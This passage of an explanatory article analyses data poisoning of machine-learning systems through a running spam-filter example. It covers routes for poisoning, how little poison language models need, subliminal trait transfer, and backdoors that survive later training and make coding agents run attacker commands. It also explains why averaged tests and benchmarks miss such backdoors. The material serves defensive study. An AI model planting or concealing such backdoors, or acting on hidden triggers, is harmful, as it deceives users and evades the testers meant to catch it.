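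A new page on the publisher's own site changes no existing data, requires nobody's permission, and has no earlier version to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that no trusted reference copy exists for Common Crawl as a whole.

### Feedback, labels and published datasets

Attackers have used user feedback to poison real systems. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and users soon got it to post abuse. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) explain in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, that Tay learned from some of its past conversations, so what users said to it tainted later ones. The attackers needed only a Twitter account. Similarly, the spammers who reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" used a button that Google provided. In both cases the attackers supplied new data through a channel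 built to receive them. The spammers' reports were false when they arrived, so there was no clean original to compare them with.

A dishonest labeller is in a similar position but is more trusted. Suppose an employee of the mail company is labelling new messages for the archive and marks one supplier's invoices as spam. The company assigned the employee to label the messages, and the employee has not changed any existing labels. The signature on the finished archive will be valid. A second person who labelled the same messages independently would expose the disagreement, but that would compare two people's judgements rather than check a file against an earlier version. If the employee instead goes back and alters labels that a colleague had approved, the altered labels can be checked against the approved version.

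Somebody may also publish a dataset that contained poisoned examples from the start. A downloaded copy will match the publisher's hash, because the publisher computed it from the poisoned file. If an attacker instead replaces an honest publisher's file, the new file won't match the original hash. Siva Kumar and colleagues give an example that involves trained models rather than data. In a public collection of models for the machine-learning software Caffe, one model's hash did not match the one its authors had issued, "indicating tampering", and 22 models had no hash at all. The mismatch proves that the file changed, but it doesn't show whether anyone meant harm.

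### The routes compared

The table gives the answers for each route in its typical form.

| Route | Did existing data change? | Was the change unauthorised? | Would a reference copy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached data store | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the copy is older than the breach |
| Data altered during download | Yes | Yes | Yes, against the sender's copy |
| Web content changed after indexing | The content did, the list did not | Not if the attacker owns the domain | Yes, if somebody saved a hash when indexing |
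| Edit timed to a snapshot | Yes | The software allows it, the site's rules do not | Not a copy of the snapshot; a later, repaired article might |
| Comment on somebody else's page | The page gained text | Not if the form is open to all | An earlier crawl shows the addition, along with honest ones |
| New pages for crawlers | No | No | No |
| False user feedback | No | Within the account's permissions, against the purpose | No |
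| Dishonest labelling | Not if the label is new | Within the job's permissions, against the purpose | No, only a second opinion would |
| Dataset poisoned by its publisher | No | No | No, the poisoned file is the reference |

The answer to all three questions is clearly yes only for a breached store and an altered download. Microsoft's short 2005 definition describes these two forms well and the others poorly. The 1999 memo is broader because it also covers added data, but the additions in its examples are unauthorised or undetectable.

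The mail filter's three sources of poisoning differ in the same way. Checking the archive against a hash of the approved file would reveal an intruder's changes, but not a dishonest labeller's false labels. Strangers can also influence the archive just by sending mail, much as someone can publish a page for a crawler to collect. Their messages don't alter anything already in the archive, and the company wants to receive them.

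Like the image datasets, the public collection is a list of addresses, so it has the same weakness. The company could save a hash of each page when adding its address and check later downloads against it. But if the pages changed as much as the images in CC-3M did over five years, about 62% of those still online would fail the check even without an attack. The company would have to inspect them by hand or throw away most of its sample.

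A comparison cannot detect false user reports because there is no earlier version to compare them with. If an attacker submits a thousand false reports through valid accounts, they arrive as new records, and the company will train on them even if it stores every one unaltered.

### The dispute over authorisation

Siva Kumar and colleagues noticed that software developers and lawyers kept describing machine-learning failures as familiar attacks such as data theft, and they wanted to show how the two differ. For each of 11 attacks, they ask whether it violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. They say poisoning does not, because the attacker needs no special privileges and sends data just as a legitimate user would. They say a violation does occur when someone compromises a model that others download, which is a supply chain attack, or when a malicious provider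 hides a backdoor in a model it trains for a customer.

The "no" is correct for Tay, false spam reports and pages written for crawlers, but not for an intruder who edits the archive, because that attack depends on the access violation the column is about. No single answer can be right for all poisoning, since the word describes what an attacker does to the model, not how they reached the data.

Supply-chain attacks and malicious providers get a "yes" on a different test, whether a trusted party is misusing its access to cause harm. A dishonest labeller does this too, but would get a "no" under the taxonomy's entry for poisoning. A backdoor would get a "no" if an outsider planted it through training examples, but a "yes" if the firm that trained the model put it there. Siva Kumar and colleagues are less certain in their text than in their summary table. They write that it "feels like" a poisoner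 is not misusing the system, and that the malicious provider's case may depend on the contract with the customer.

They also classify poisoning as an attack on integrity, which they define as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. But if a poisoner violates no authorisation, it is hard to see how poisoning harms integrity in this sense. The two entries are consistent only if they refer to different permissions. Twitter users, for example, had permission to send Tay messages but not to change how it behaved, and their messages changed its behaviour. On this reading, the attackers exceeded their authority, although no access rule recorded the limit.

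The narrow answer is still useful to lawyers, though an engineer who has to protect a training set needs to know more. Siva Kumar and colleagues also wrote for lawyers, and in their entry on supply chains they ask whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could punish someone who tampers with a shared model. That law deals with unauthorised access to computers, so a lawyer needs to know whether the attacker got past an access control.

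Shostack (2020) objected in *Threat Modeling Thursday* that the column is unclear without a diagram of the system. His example was the taxonomy's case of an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray so that a finished model reports an abnormality. This is not poisoning, because it changes the model's input and leaves the training data alone. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the attack requires no special privileges. Shostack sketched how such a system might work and pointed out that an attacker who had altered the image would still need permission to write it back to the hospital's image store. In his view, the attacker had committed at least one traditional misuse, tampering.

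His objection also applies to poisoning. On the mail company's diagram, only the programs and people the company put there have arrows into the archive, so an intruder's edit is a flow that should not exist, but false reports travel along an arrow the company drew. The diagram therefore separates cases that the taxonomy's single "no" combines. It does not settle whether the false reports are unauthorised, because an arrow shows where data may go but not the purpose for which the company accepts it. Shostack also suggested that the taxonomy should define "misuse" and "traditional notions" precisely, and those definitions would help more with the false reports than a diagram would.

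He doubted that analysts using STRIDE would discover the X-ray attack without special training. He left open whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE or to build a new model for them.

### The crawler as a trusted entity

One argument for classing all poisoning as tampering is that the 1999 memo includes "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly". A developer's crawler is a trusted entity. If it collects a page that an attacker planted and adds the text to the training set, the attacker seems to have caused such a modification without accessing the developer's computers.

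Most of the phrase fits. The crawler belongs to the developer, it has permission to write, and adding data counts as modifying the data. The word "improperly" is harder to apply, because a crawler built to save every page it finds works correctly when it saves a planted page, and so does the developer's storage system.

A write to the training set is improper if it breaks the developer's rules about what belongs there. The developers of TildeOpen, for example, excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. If the network moved its articles to an address not yet on their list and the filter let them through, the attacker would have caused a trusted program to write something its owners had ruled out, which could fairly be called tampering. The same articles would break no rule if the developer accepted every page.

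One could instead call a write improper whenever it helps make the model behave as an attacker wants, which would make all poisoning tampering by definition. But an engineer would then have to know how a write affected the model before deciding whether anyone had tampered with the data, and hashes and access rules don't measure that effect.

The argument works better for some other poisoning routes. A dataset of web addresses and captions is meant to deliver the images that the maintainer captioned, so a program that saves a different image has written the wrong data, even if the domain's new owner was free to publish that image. The mail company's report button is for reporting mail that users honestly consider spam. If the company states this in its terms of use, a thousand false reports cause its intake program to write data improperly, and the 1999 definition covers them.

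Tampering does not include clean-label poisoning, such as real spam filled with the word "invoice", because users report those messages truthfully and the intake program records the reports correctly.

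## How poisoned data produces wrong outputs without an error

A program that reads a stored file or receives a network packet gets the bytes that another program wrote or sent, unless something changed them in between. Training data, however, are converted into parameters. The mail company's training program reads 100,000 messages and writes one file of parameters. Each message changes many parameters slightly, and each parameter reflects many messages, so nobody can open the finished filter and find the part that holds a user's false report.

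### The attacker's problem and the trainer's

Cinà and colleagues write poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. In slightly simplified notation, an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general chooses δ from Δ so as to maximise

L(V, θ′)

where θ′ is the θ that minimises

T(D ∪ P(δ), θ)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the mail filter |
|---|---|---|
| D | Clean training examples | The week's honest messages and labels |
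| P(δ) | The attacker's examples, after the changes δ | Spam the attacker sends, or false reports |
| Δ | All the changes the attacker is able and willing to make | The wording of the attacker's own messages, but not the staff's labels |
| T | The training loss, usually with a penalty for extreme parameters | The average that the training program minimises |
| θ′ | The parameters that training arrives at | The filter the company releases |
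| V | Clean examples kept out of training | Honest mail with correct labels |
| L | The loss on those examples | How badly the filter sorts honest mail |

The inner problem is ordinary training on both sets together (∪ means "combined with"). The attacker can influence θ′ only through δ.

In this version the attacker and the company want opposite things, since one tries to raise the loss on honest mail and the other to lower it. For targeted poisoning, the attacker instead minimises

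L(V, θ′) + L(Vₜ, θ′)

Vₜ contains the chosen inputs, paired with the verdicts the attacker wants for them. The sum is small only if the filter gives those verdicts and stays accurate on everything else. The formula for a backdoor is the same, except that the inputs in Vₜ carry the trigger. In both cases the attacker, like the company, wants the filter to score well on tests, so the attack is designed to show no symptoms.

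The formula defines the attack precisely, but it is seldom practical to use because the attacker would have to work out the result of training for every candidate δ. Cinà and colleagues judged that early methods of this kind needed too much computation for large neural networks, and many attackers in the literature pick a trigger in advance instead. Researchers therefore mostly have to run experiments to find out how well poisoning works.

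### Harm in the combination of records

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) kept a set of poisoned examples fixed and changed only the clean examples around them. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to always answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users who introduced themselves as Michael. They kept only replies made up of numbers, so no example contained a German word. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these exchanges. It never answered in German, whether or not a question mentioned Michael.

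Next they mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 number lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The model they trained on this mixture answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned examples alone for just as long produced no German, so the extra training time does not explain the change. Using twenty times as many poisoned examples, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

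Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples lead training to link German to the name Michael instead of the number task. The name and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training could link German to either. Without the clean examples, it tends to link German to the task, which is more prominent. That link has no effect on ordinary questions because they contain no number task. The clean examples contain the task without any German influence, which makes the name the better explanation, and the name can occur in any conversation.

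They express this in a simple statistical model. With p poisoned and n clean examples, the share of the trait that the student model picks up is

1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

The number q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c represent how strongly the training penalty resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 by hand, for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives 3% with no clean examples and 76% with 100,000 closely matching ones. These results are near the measured 0% and 72%, but the agreement is weak evidence because the constants were hand-picked. The formula also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

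The effect also occurs in a much simpler system. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on images that included 500 poisoned examples, which showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and were labelled 7. When they put the patch on digits that had not been poisoned (5, 6, 8 and 9), the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of the other digits instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between patched and unpatched images of the same digits rather than from the amount of added data.

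A mail filter could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an attacker adds messages to the training set that are labelled as legitimate, and all of them use a common newsletter layout and contain an odd phrase. From these messages alone, the filter might learn to treat the layout as a sign of legitimate mail. But the company's correct records can help create a backdoor. If its archive is full of spam with that layout and without the phrase, the filter will learn to treat the phrase as the sign instead.

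A company that buys training data might train a trial model on a supplier's dataset alone, find nothing wrong, and then mix the dataset with its own. Clarke and colleagues' result means that this trial does not show that the dataset is safe. They worked mainly with two small language models and with poison they had made themselves, so the size of the risk in a large commercial system is unknown. The clean data also had to resemble the poison for the effect to appear. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared.

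People who inspect a poisoned record can also miss its effect. Cinà and colleagues describe attacks on image classifiers that slightly alter a picture so that the network represents it internally in almost the same way as a chosen target picture. The altered picture looks unremarkable and keeps its correct label, but after fine-tuning on it, the network gives that label to the target. These attacks work less well if the attacker does not know the details of the network.

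### Traits carried by unrelated data

The German number lists depend on an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues gave one model (the teacher) a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model (the student) trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred when both started as copies of the same model, but not when they started from different models.

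Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether more complicated traits pass in the same way. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number sequences containing no names or French. A student trained on these sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names, so part of the backdoor passed through the numbers. In another experiment, a teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Students trained on those answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the original model.

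A person who checked these datasets for harmful content would have found nothing to remove. Researchers disagree about how often the effect occurs outside such experiments. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also usually disappeared when the model's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect was typically absent when they trained all the parameters, though more data made it stronger. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a more reliable variant that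 does not need LoRA.

This effect poses little risk to the mail company, which trains its model from scratch on messages that no related model generated. It matters more to a developer who downloads a model and fine-tunes it on text from a related model. That developer could also pass on an unwanted trait by accident.

### How much poison an attack needs

For a common word in SpamBayes, poison matters less as a company collects more clean data, because the poison makes up a smaller share of the total. In the earlier calculation, 100 spam messages containing "invoice" raised the word's score from 0.09 to 0.52 in a training set of 10,000. In a set ten times as large with the same proportions, they would raise it only to 0.17.

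If a word occurs only in the attacker's messages, and these are labeled "legitimate", its raw score is 0, the strongest possible sign of legitimate mail. Adding clean messages does not change this score, because none of them contains the word.

Language models learn in a far more complicated way, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to each training set, to test whether the model would produce gibberish after the trigger.

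Souly and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack.

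Researchers had usually stated the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer than small ones. Souly and colleagues' results are good evidence against the assumption that large models are safer. The results do not show that 250 is a universal threshold, because the attack tested made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to give a model a hidden habit of misusing software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but this attack needed more of them.

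Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a still more complicated behaviour. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text and then turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command, and it survived the later, clean stages of training. When poison made up 0.1% of the web text, their largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and their smallest (0.6 billion) did so on 13.1%. The attack still worked occasionally at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, so a similar amount of poison achieved much less when the behaviour was harder to learn.

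Dilution does help in some settings. Clarke and colleagues cite work on training from human preferences in which poison failed to create a backdoor that worked on any request when it made up less than about 5% of the data. In their own experiments, the German habit weakened again when there was so much clean data that a typical batch (the small group of examples processed together in training) contained less than one poisoned example.

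All these counts refer to documents that reach the final training set. Graf and colleagues consider it feasible for an attacker to get 250 poisoned documents through the filters with automated web comments, but they estimate that the attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages.

### Why the model raises no error

A program raises an error when one of its checks fails, for example because a file is missing or a hash doesn't match. The mail filter returns "spam" or "legitimate", and either is a valid output for any message. The filter could raise an error for a wrong verdict only if it had the correct label to compare against, and the company uses a filter because nobody has labelled the incoming mail.

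The training run produces no warning either, because it computes the loss as if the attacker's labels were correct. A model that fits the poisoned examples closely therefore has a lower training loss than one that doesn't.

The company's 10,000 test messages, with labels it believes are correct, come from the same archive as much of the training data. If a dishonest employee labels one supplier's invoices as spam, the false labels will go into both sets. A filter that has learned to block the supplier will then score higher on the test than one that hasn't. In Cinà and colleagues' formula, V contains only clean examples, but the company has to ensure this itself.

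Even a test on clean data can miss the change, because its result is usually an average. On five standard tests of general ability, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. When given ordinary requests for computer commands, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command. A tester who did not know the trigger would have had no reason to reject the models based on these results.

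Poisoning is more troubling when it needs no trigger, because ordinary users can then run into the false content. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of a study by Alber, Yang and colleagues, describes how the researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, where team member Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The most popular open benchmarks for medical language models did not test for these errors, so they did not detect the poisoned models. A program that checked the models' statements against a database of biomedical relationships caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation.

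Asking a model about the poisoned subject may still not reveal the poisoning. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained control models on the same text with the true capitals. They tested each model with direct questions and with a game. In the game, a program with fixed rules had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions about groups of cities.

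After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of the direct tests, but the program in the game picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. After 500 false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. A tester could therefore ask about the exact fact the attacker had changed, get the right answer, and release a model that leads to wrong decisions.

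Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely stated that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Models trained on these posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Some answers still mentioned the arrests without the false number, so a test that looked only for that number would have passed them.

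### The arithmetic for the mail filter

Suppose the filter is right 95% of the time, and an attacker has taught it to block one supplier whose messages make up 0.1% of the mail. The error rate for that supplier rises from 5% to 100%, and nothing else changes. Overall accuracy falls by

0.001 × (1.00 − 0.05) = 0.00095

or 0.095 percentage points, from 95% to 94.905%.

The company measures accuracy on a sample of 10,000 messages, and another sample would give a slightly different result. For a filter with a true accuracy of 95%, about 95% of such results fall within

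1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0043

or 0.43 percentage points, of the true value. This margin is more than four times the drop. In whole messages, the test normally produces about 500 errors, give or take 43, and the attack adds 9 or 10. To make the margin as small as the drop, the company would need about 200,000 test messages, twice as many as it trains on.

Using the same test messages every week removes some of this uncertainty, because an unusually hard sample is then equally hard for every version of the filter. But retraining also changes verdicts unrelated to the attack. If it changes 100 of them, and each is equally likely to become right or wrong, the number of errors will typically move by up to 20 in either direction, so the attack's 9 or 10 extra errors would still not stand out.

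These errors would stand out if the company broke the results down by sender. The test set contains about ten messages from the supplier, and the model would get all ten wrong. If errors were independent and the error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be about one in 10 trillion. One supplier's invoices resemble one another, so their errors are not really independent, but ten out of ten would still justify a closer look. The breakdown is less useful for small senders, because a supplier with 0.01% of the mail has on average one message in the test set, and a single error is unremarkable.

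A backdoor is harder to find by testing, because the test must contain the trigger. If the trigger phrase occurs in one message in 100,000, the chance that a test set of 10,000 includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 300,000 test messages. Even if the phrase does turn up once, the filter makes one more mistake among roughly 500, and accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. If honest people never use the phrase, a test set of honest mail will not contain it at any size.

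### Poisoning that is easy to notice

Strong indiscriminate poisoning shows up in an ordinary test. If it lowers the filter's accuracy from 95% to 90%, the drop is more than ten times the sampling margin. After the attack that made SpamBayes nearly useless, the filter would have failed any test on honest mail, and users would have complained as soon as their mail disappeared. Cinà and colleagues consider this kind of attack unworkable for a dishonest firm that trains a model for a customer, since the customer would test the model and reject it.

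A weaker indiscriminate attack can stay within the test's margin of error. A drop of 0.3 percentage points would look like chance on 10,000 test messages but would cause 3,000 extra mistakes in a million. Some indiscriminate attacks don't reduce accuracy at all. Cinà and colleagues mention sponge poisoning, which makes a model slow to respond. An accuracy test would miss this, but timing the responses would reveal it.

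Too much poisoned data can also expose a backdoor. In the *SilentCall* experiments, clean examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the bad behaviour also appeared in responses to ordinary requests, where a tester could see it without knowing the trigger. An attacker therefore needs to use enough poisoned examples to create the backdoor without exposing it.

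How noticeable an attack is also depends on who sees the output. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' attack causes no error message, but a reader will recognise it at once. Anybody on Twitter could read the abuse that Tay posted. When the mail filter puts an invoice in the spam folder, the recipient, who would object, does not see it.

### Ordinary faults with the same symptoms

Suppose the company discovers that its filter is blocking a supplier. An attacker may have sent false reports, but there are other possible causes. The supplier may have redesigned its invoices so that they now resemble a current spam campaign. This is drift, a change in the data the model receives after training. Users tired of the supplier's payment reminders may have pressed the spam button, which is label noise, or honest mislabelling. Or a bug in the intake program may have swapped the labels on messages in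 one format.

All these cases can produce the same faulty filter, except drift, where the mail changes but the filter doesn't. A thousand careless reports can contain the same records as a thousand malicious ones, and then no test of the finished filter can show which kind it was trained on. The company has to find out where the records came from and who sent them.

Ordinary training can also cause damage that looks like poisoning. Tian and Rizoiu tested one of their models on 14,042 general knowledge questions before and after training it on false capitals, and its score fell by 4.39 percentage points. The control model, trained on the same text with the true capitals, lost only 0.31 points less, a difference small enough to be chance. When they repeated the experiment with a false fact about the spleen, the poisoned model's score fell by about 8 points, within 0.21 points of its control's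 drop. Most of the loss was probably forgetting, which is common when a model continues training on new material.

Tian and Rizoiu could separate the two causes because they made the poison themselves and could train a matching model without it. A company that suspects an attack does not know which records to leave out. It can retrain without one source at a time, such as last week's user reports, and check whether the supplier's invoices get through again. If they do, the company has found the source of the problem, but honest mistakes in those reports would have produced the same result.

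## The delay between the change and the harm

Leaving out one source at a time works only while the company still has its data and knows where each record came from. Poisoned data can cause harm weeks or months after it arrives. By then the company may have deleted or merged the records an investigator needs.

### One record from collection to discovery

Suppose a user of the mail filter falsely reports a supplier's invoice as spam, as part of a larger campaign. The company later gives the finished filter to a subsidiary, which adapts it to its own mail.

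| Stage | What could still reveal the false report | What the company may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The invoice, the account, the time, and the account's other reports | Any detail the intake program does not save |
| Curation | A burst of similar reports, or a second opinion on the label | The burst, if a program removes near-duplicates, and the source, if the merged file does not record it |
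| Training | The training set, kept next to the model it produced | The link between one record and its effect |
| Release | A test on this supplier's mail | The training set, if next week's overwrites it |
| Reuse | The subsidiary's own tests, or a scan of the parameters | Control over copies of the filter; the subsidiary never had the data |
| First affected message | The invoice and the wrong verdict, side by side | Both, if nobody keeps them |
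| Discovery | Complaints, saved models and any remaining logs | Time, while more logs expire |

In a backdoor attack, the first affected message would be the first to contain the trigger. Here the supplier's next invoice is enough.

Removing near-duplicates is a routine cleaning step. It may weaken the attack, because fewer false records remain, but it also removes the clearest sign of a campaign.

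A poisoned record is much harder to trace after training. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the research institute IAPS, warns that poisoned examples can compromise a model "while leaving no obvious fingerprints". Less obvious traces may remain, however. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes a scan that relies on the tendency of poisoned language models to memorise their training data. Defenders can run the scan without knowing the trigger or the attacker's aim. But even if it recovers some of the poisoned data, it cannot show who supplied that data.

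An organisation that receives only a finished model has less to examine. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) write in *Kerkoporta* that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of reliable systems have long dealt with causes that come well before their effects. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define three terms that cover accidents and attacks alike:

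- A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. For example, a billing program might have a mistake in a line that runs only on 29 February. The mistake is a fault that usually lies dormant for four years. When the line runs, it computes a wrong date, which is an error. The program fails when that date appears on a customer's bill. The failure is signalled if the system detects it and warns the user, and unsignalled if it doesn't.

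A backdoor fits this scheme well. Its trigger is what Avižienis and colleagues call an activation pattern, an input that makes a dormant fault active. In the mail filter, the fault is the learned link between an odd phrase and the verdict "legitimate". When spam with that phrase arrives, the filter computes too low a spam score (an error) and delivers the message (a failure). The failure is unsignalled because nothing in the system checks the verdict.

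Avižienis and colleagues distinguish faults that enter during development from faults that arise in use, but they count every modification of a running system as development. Each weekly retraining can therefore introduce a new development fault, even in a filter that has been in service for years.

The term "silent failure" can cause confusion. In the older vocabulary, it means that a system delivers nothing at all. Writers on machine learning often use it for a wrong output that sets off no alarm, which the older vocabulary calls an unsignalled failure.

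The scheme also separates the delay before a failure occurs from the delay before somebody notices it. A backdoor can lie dormant for months and then cause a failure that somebody notices within a minute, such as the deletion of a user's files. The false reports about the supplier have almost no dormant period, because the filter misfiles the first invoice it receives after release, but the harm continues because nobody notices the failures.

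By these definitions, a poisoned model is faulty before its trigger appears, even though it has not yet failed. It arguably also contains an error, because its parameters are part of the system's state and may lead to a failure. On this reading, training activated a fault in the data and left an undetected error in the model. Avižienis and colleagues recognize that some errors never cause a failure, because the system never needs the affected part of its state. Whether or not the backdoor counts as an error, a company that finds one has a defect to deal with, even if nobody has been harmed.

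The fit is worse when someone has to identify the fault. A programmer can point to the faulty line in the billing program, but honest and false reports shape the same parameters in the filter. Sometimes no single set of records causes the failure on its own. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments with number lists, Qwen3-8B did not answer in German unless it was trained on poisoned and clean examples together. Avižienis and colleagues discuss failures with several coexisting causes, but it would be odd to call correct, honestly collected data a fault.

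"Correct service" is also hard to define. The filter's labelled examples are the closest thing it has to a specification. A false label changes that specification, and blocking the supplier is correct under the changed version. Avižienis and colleagues recognise that a specification can itself be wrong, and that people may have to judge whether a failure has occurred.

Even a clean filter fails on 5% of its messages. For systems that sometimes fail, Avižienis and colleagues use the term "dependability failure", which means that service failures have become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The attack on the supplier barely raises the overall error rate, so it is unlikely to breach a limit on frequency. To call the result a dependability failure, the company would have to decide that losing all of one supplier's mail is too severe.

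### Persistence through later training

The mail company trains each filter from scratch, so poison affects a new version only if it is still in the data. Language model developers, by contrast, usually train a model on a huge amount of text (pretraining) and then adjust the same parameters in several further rounds (post-training). One might expect these later rounds to remove a backdoor.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into language models, and a range of safety-training methods failed to remove them, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts. The researchers had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the result left open whether poison that an outsider put in the pretraining text would last as long.

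Hu and colleagues have since found that a backdoor planted only in the pretraining text can emerge after clean fine-tuning. Straight after pretraining, their largest model rarely ran the attacker's command, because it had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A developer who tested the model at that point would have found little, even with the right trigger. The first round of clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor emerged. The attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after that round, 91.3% after training on human preferences, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful answers.

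Those figures are for a naturally occurring trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, they were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The form of the poison had an even larger effect. Documents that stated the link between the file path and the command as a fact produced the 92.7%, while sample conversations that demonstrated it produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of responding but do not correct a false belief. Poison can therefore persist but does not always do so, and a filter that screens only for suspicious conversations would miss the more durable kind.

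The choice of trigger also affects how long a backdoor stays dormant. An attacker has to place a rare string where the agent will read it, but a backdoor triggered by the company's own file paths can activate without further action by the attacker. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes altered coding models that behaved normally on every task tested outside the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, but inserted harmful code every time they were asked to change the kernel. A web developer might use such a model for years without triggering the backdoor that a kernel developer would trigger on the first day.

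Even someone who found the poisoned documents might not know what harm they would do. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the agent's command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker can change that script at any time after the model's release.

Compressing a model, for example by rounding its parameters so that it fits on a smaller computer, creates a similar problem to fine-tuning it, because the supplier tested a slightly different model.

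### Poisoned data and checkpoints for coding agents

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues published *Trained to betray*, a report on poisoning after pretraining. They warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, and a coding agent is a language model connected to a program, known as a harness, that carries out its commands.

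The report shares three authors with *Kerkoporta*, which tests this kind of attack in detail. Syros and colleagues imagined an attacker who fine-tunes an open model on poisoned records of coding sessions, then publishes it and can no longer control who uses it or in which harness. They added clean copies of the same sessions, without the trigger, so that the model would respond only to the trigger.

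The experiment tested two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on five software projects unlike the training tasks. With one poisoned record for every two ordinary ones, the attack succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials, depending on the model and the command. The final dataset also included as many clean copies as poisoned records, so a quarter of it was poisoned. With at most one poisoned record for every ten ordinary ones, the tested attack never worked on these projects. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about suppliers who control a whole dataset or model, but provides little evidence about a stranger who slips in a few records.

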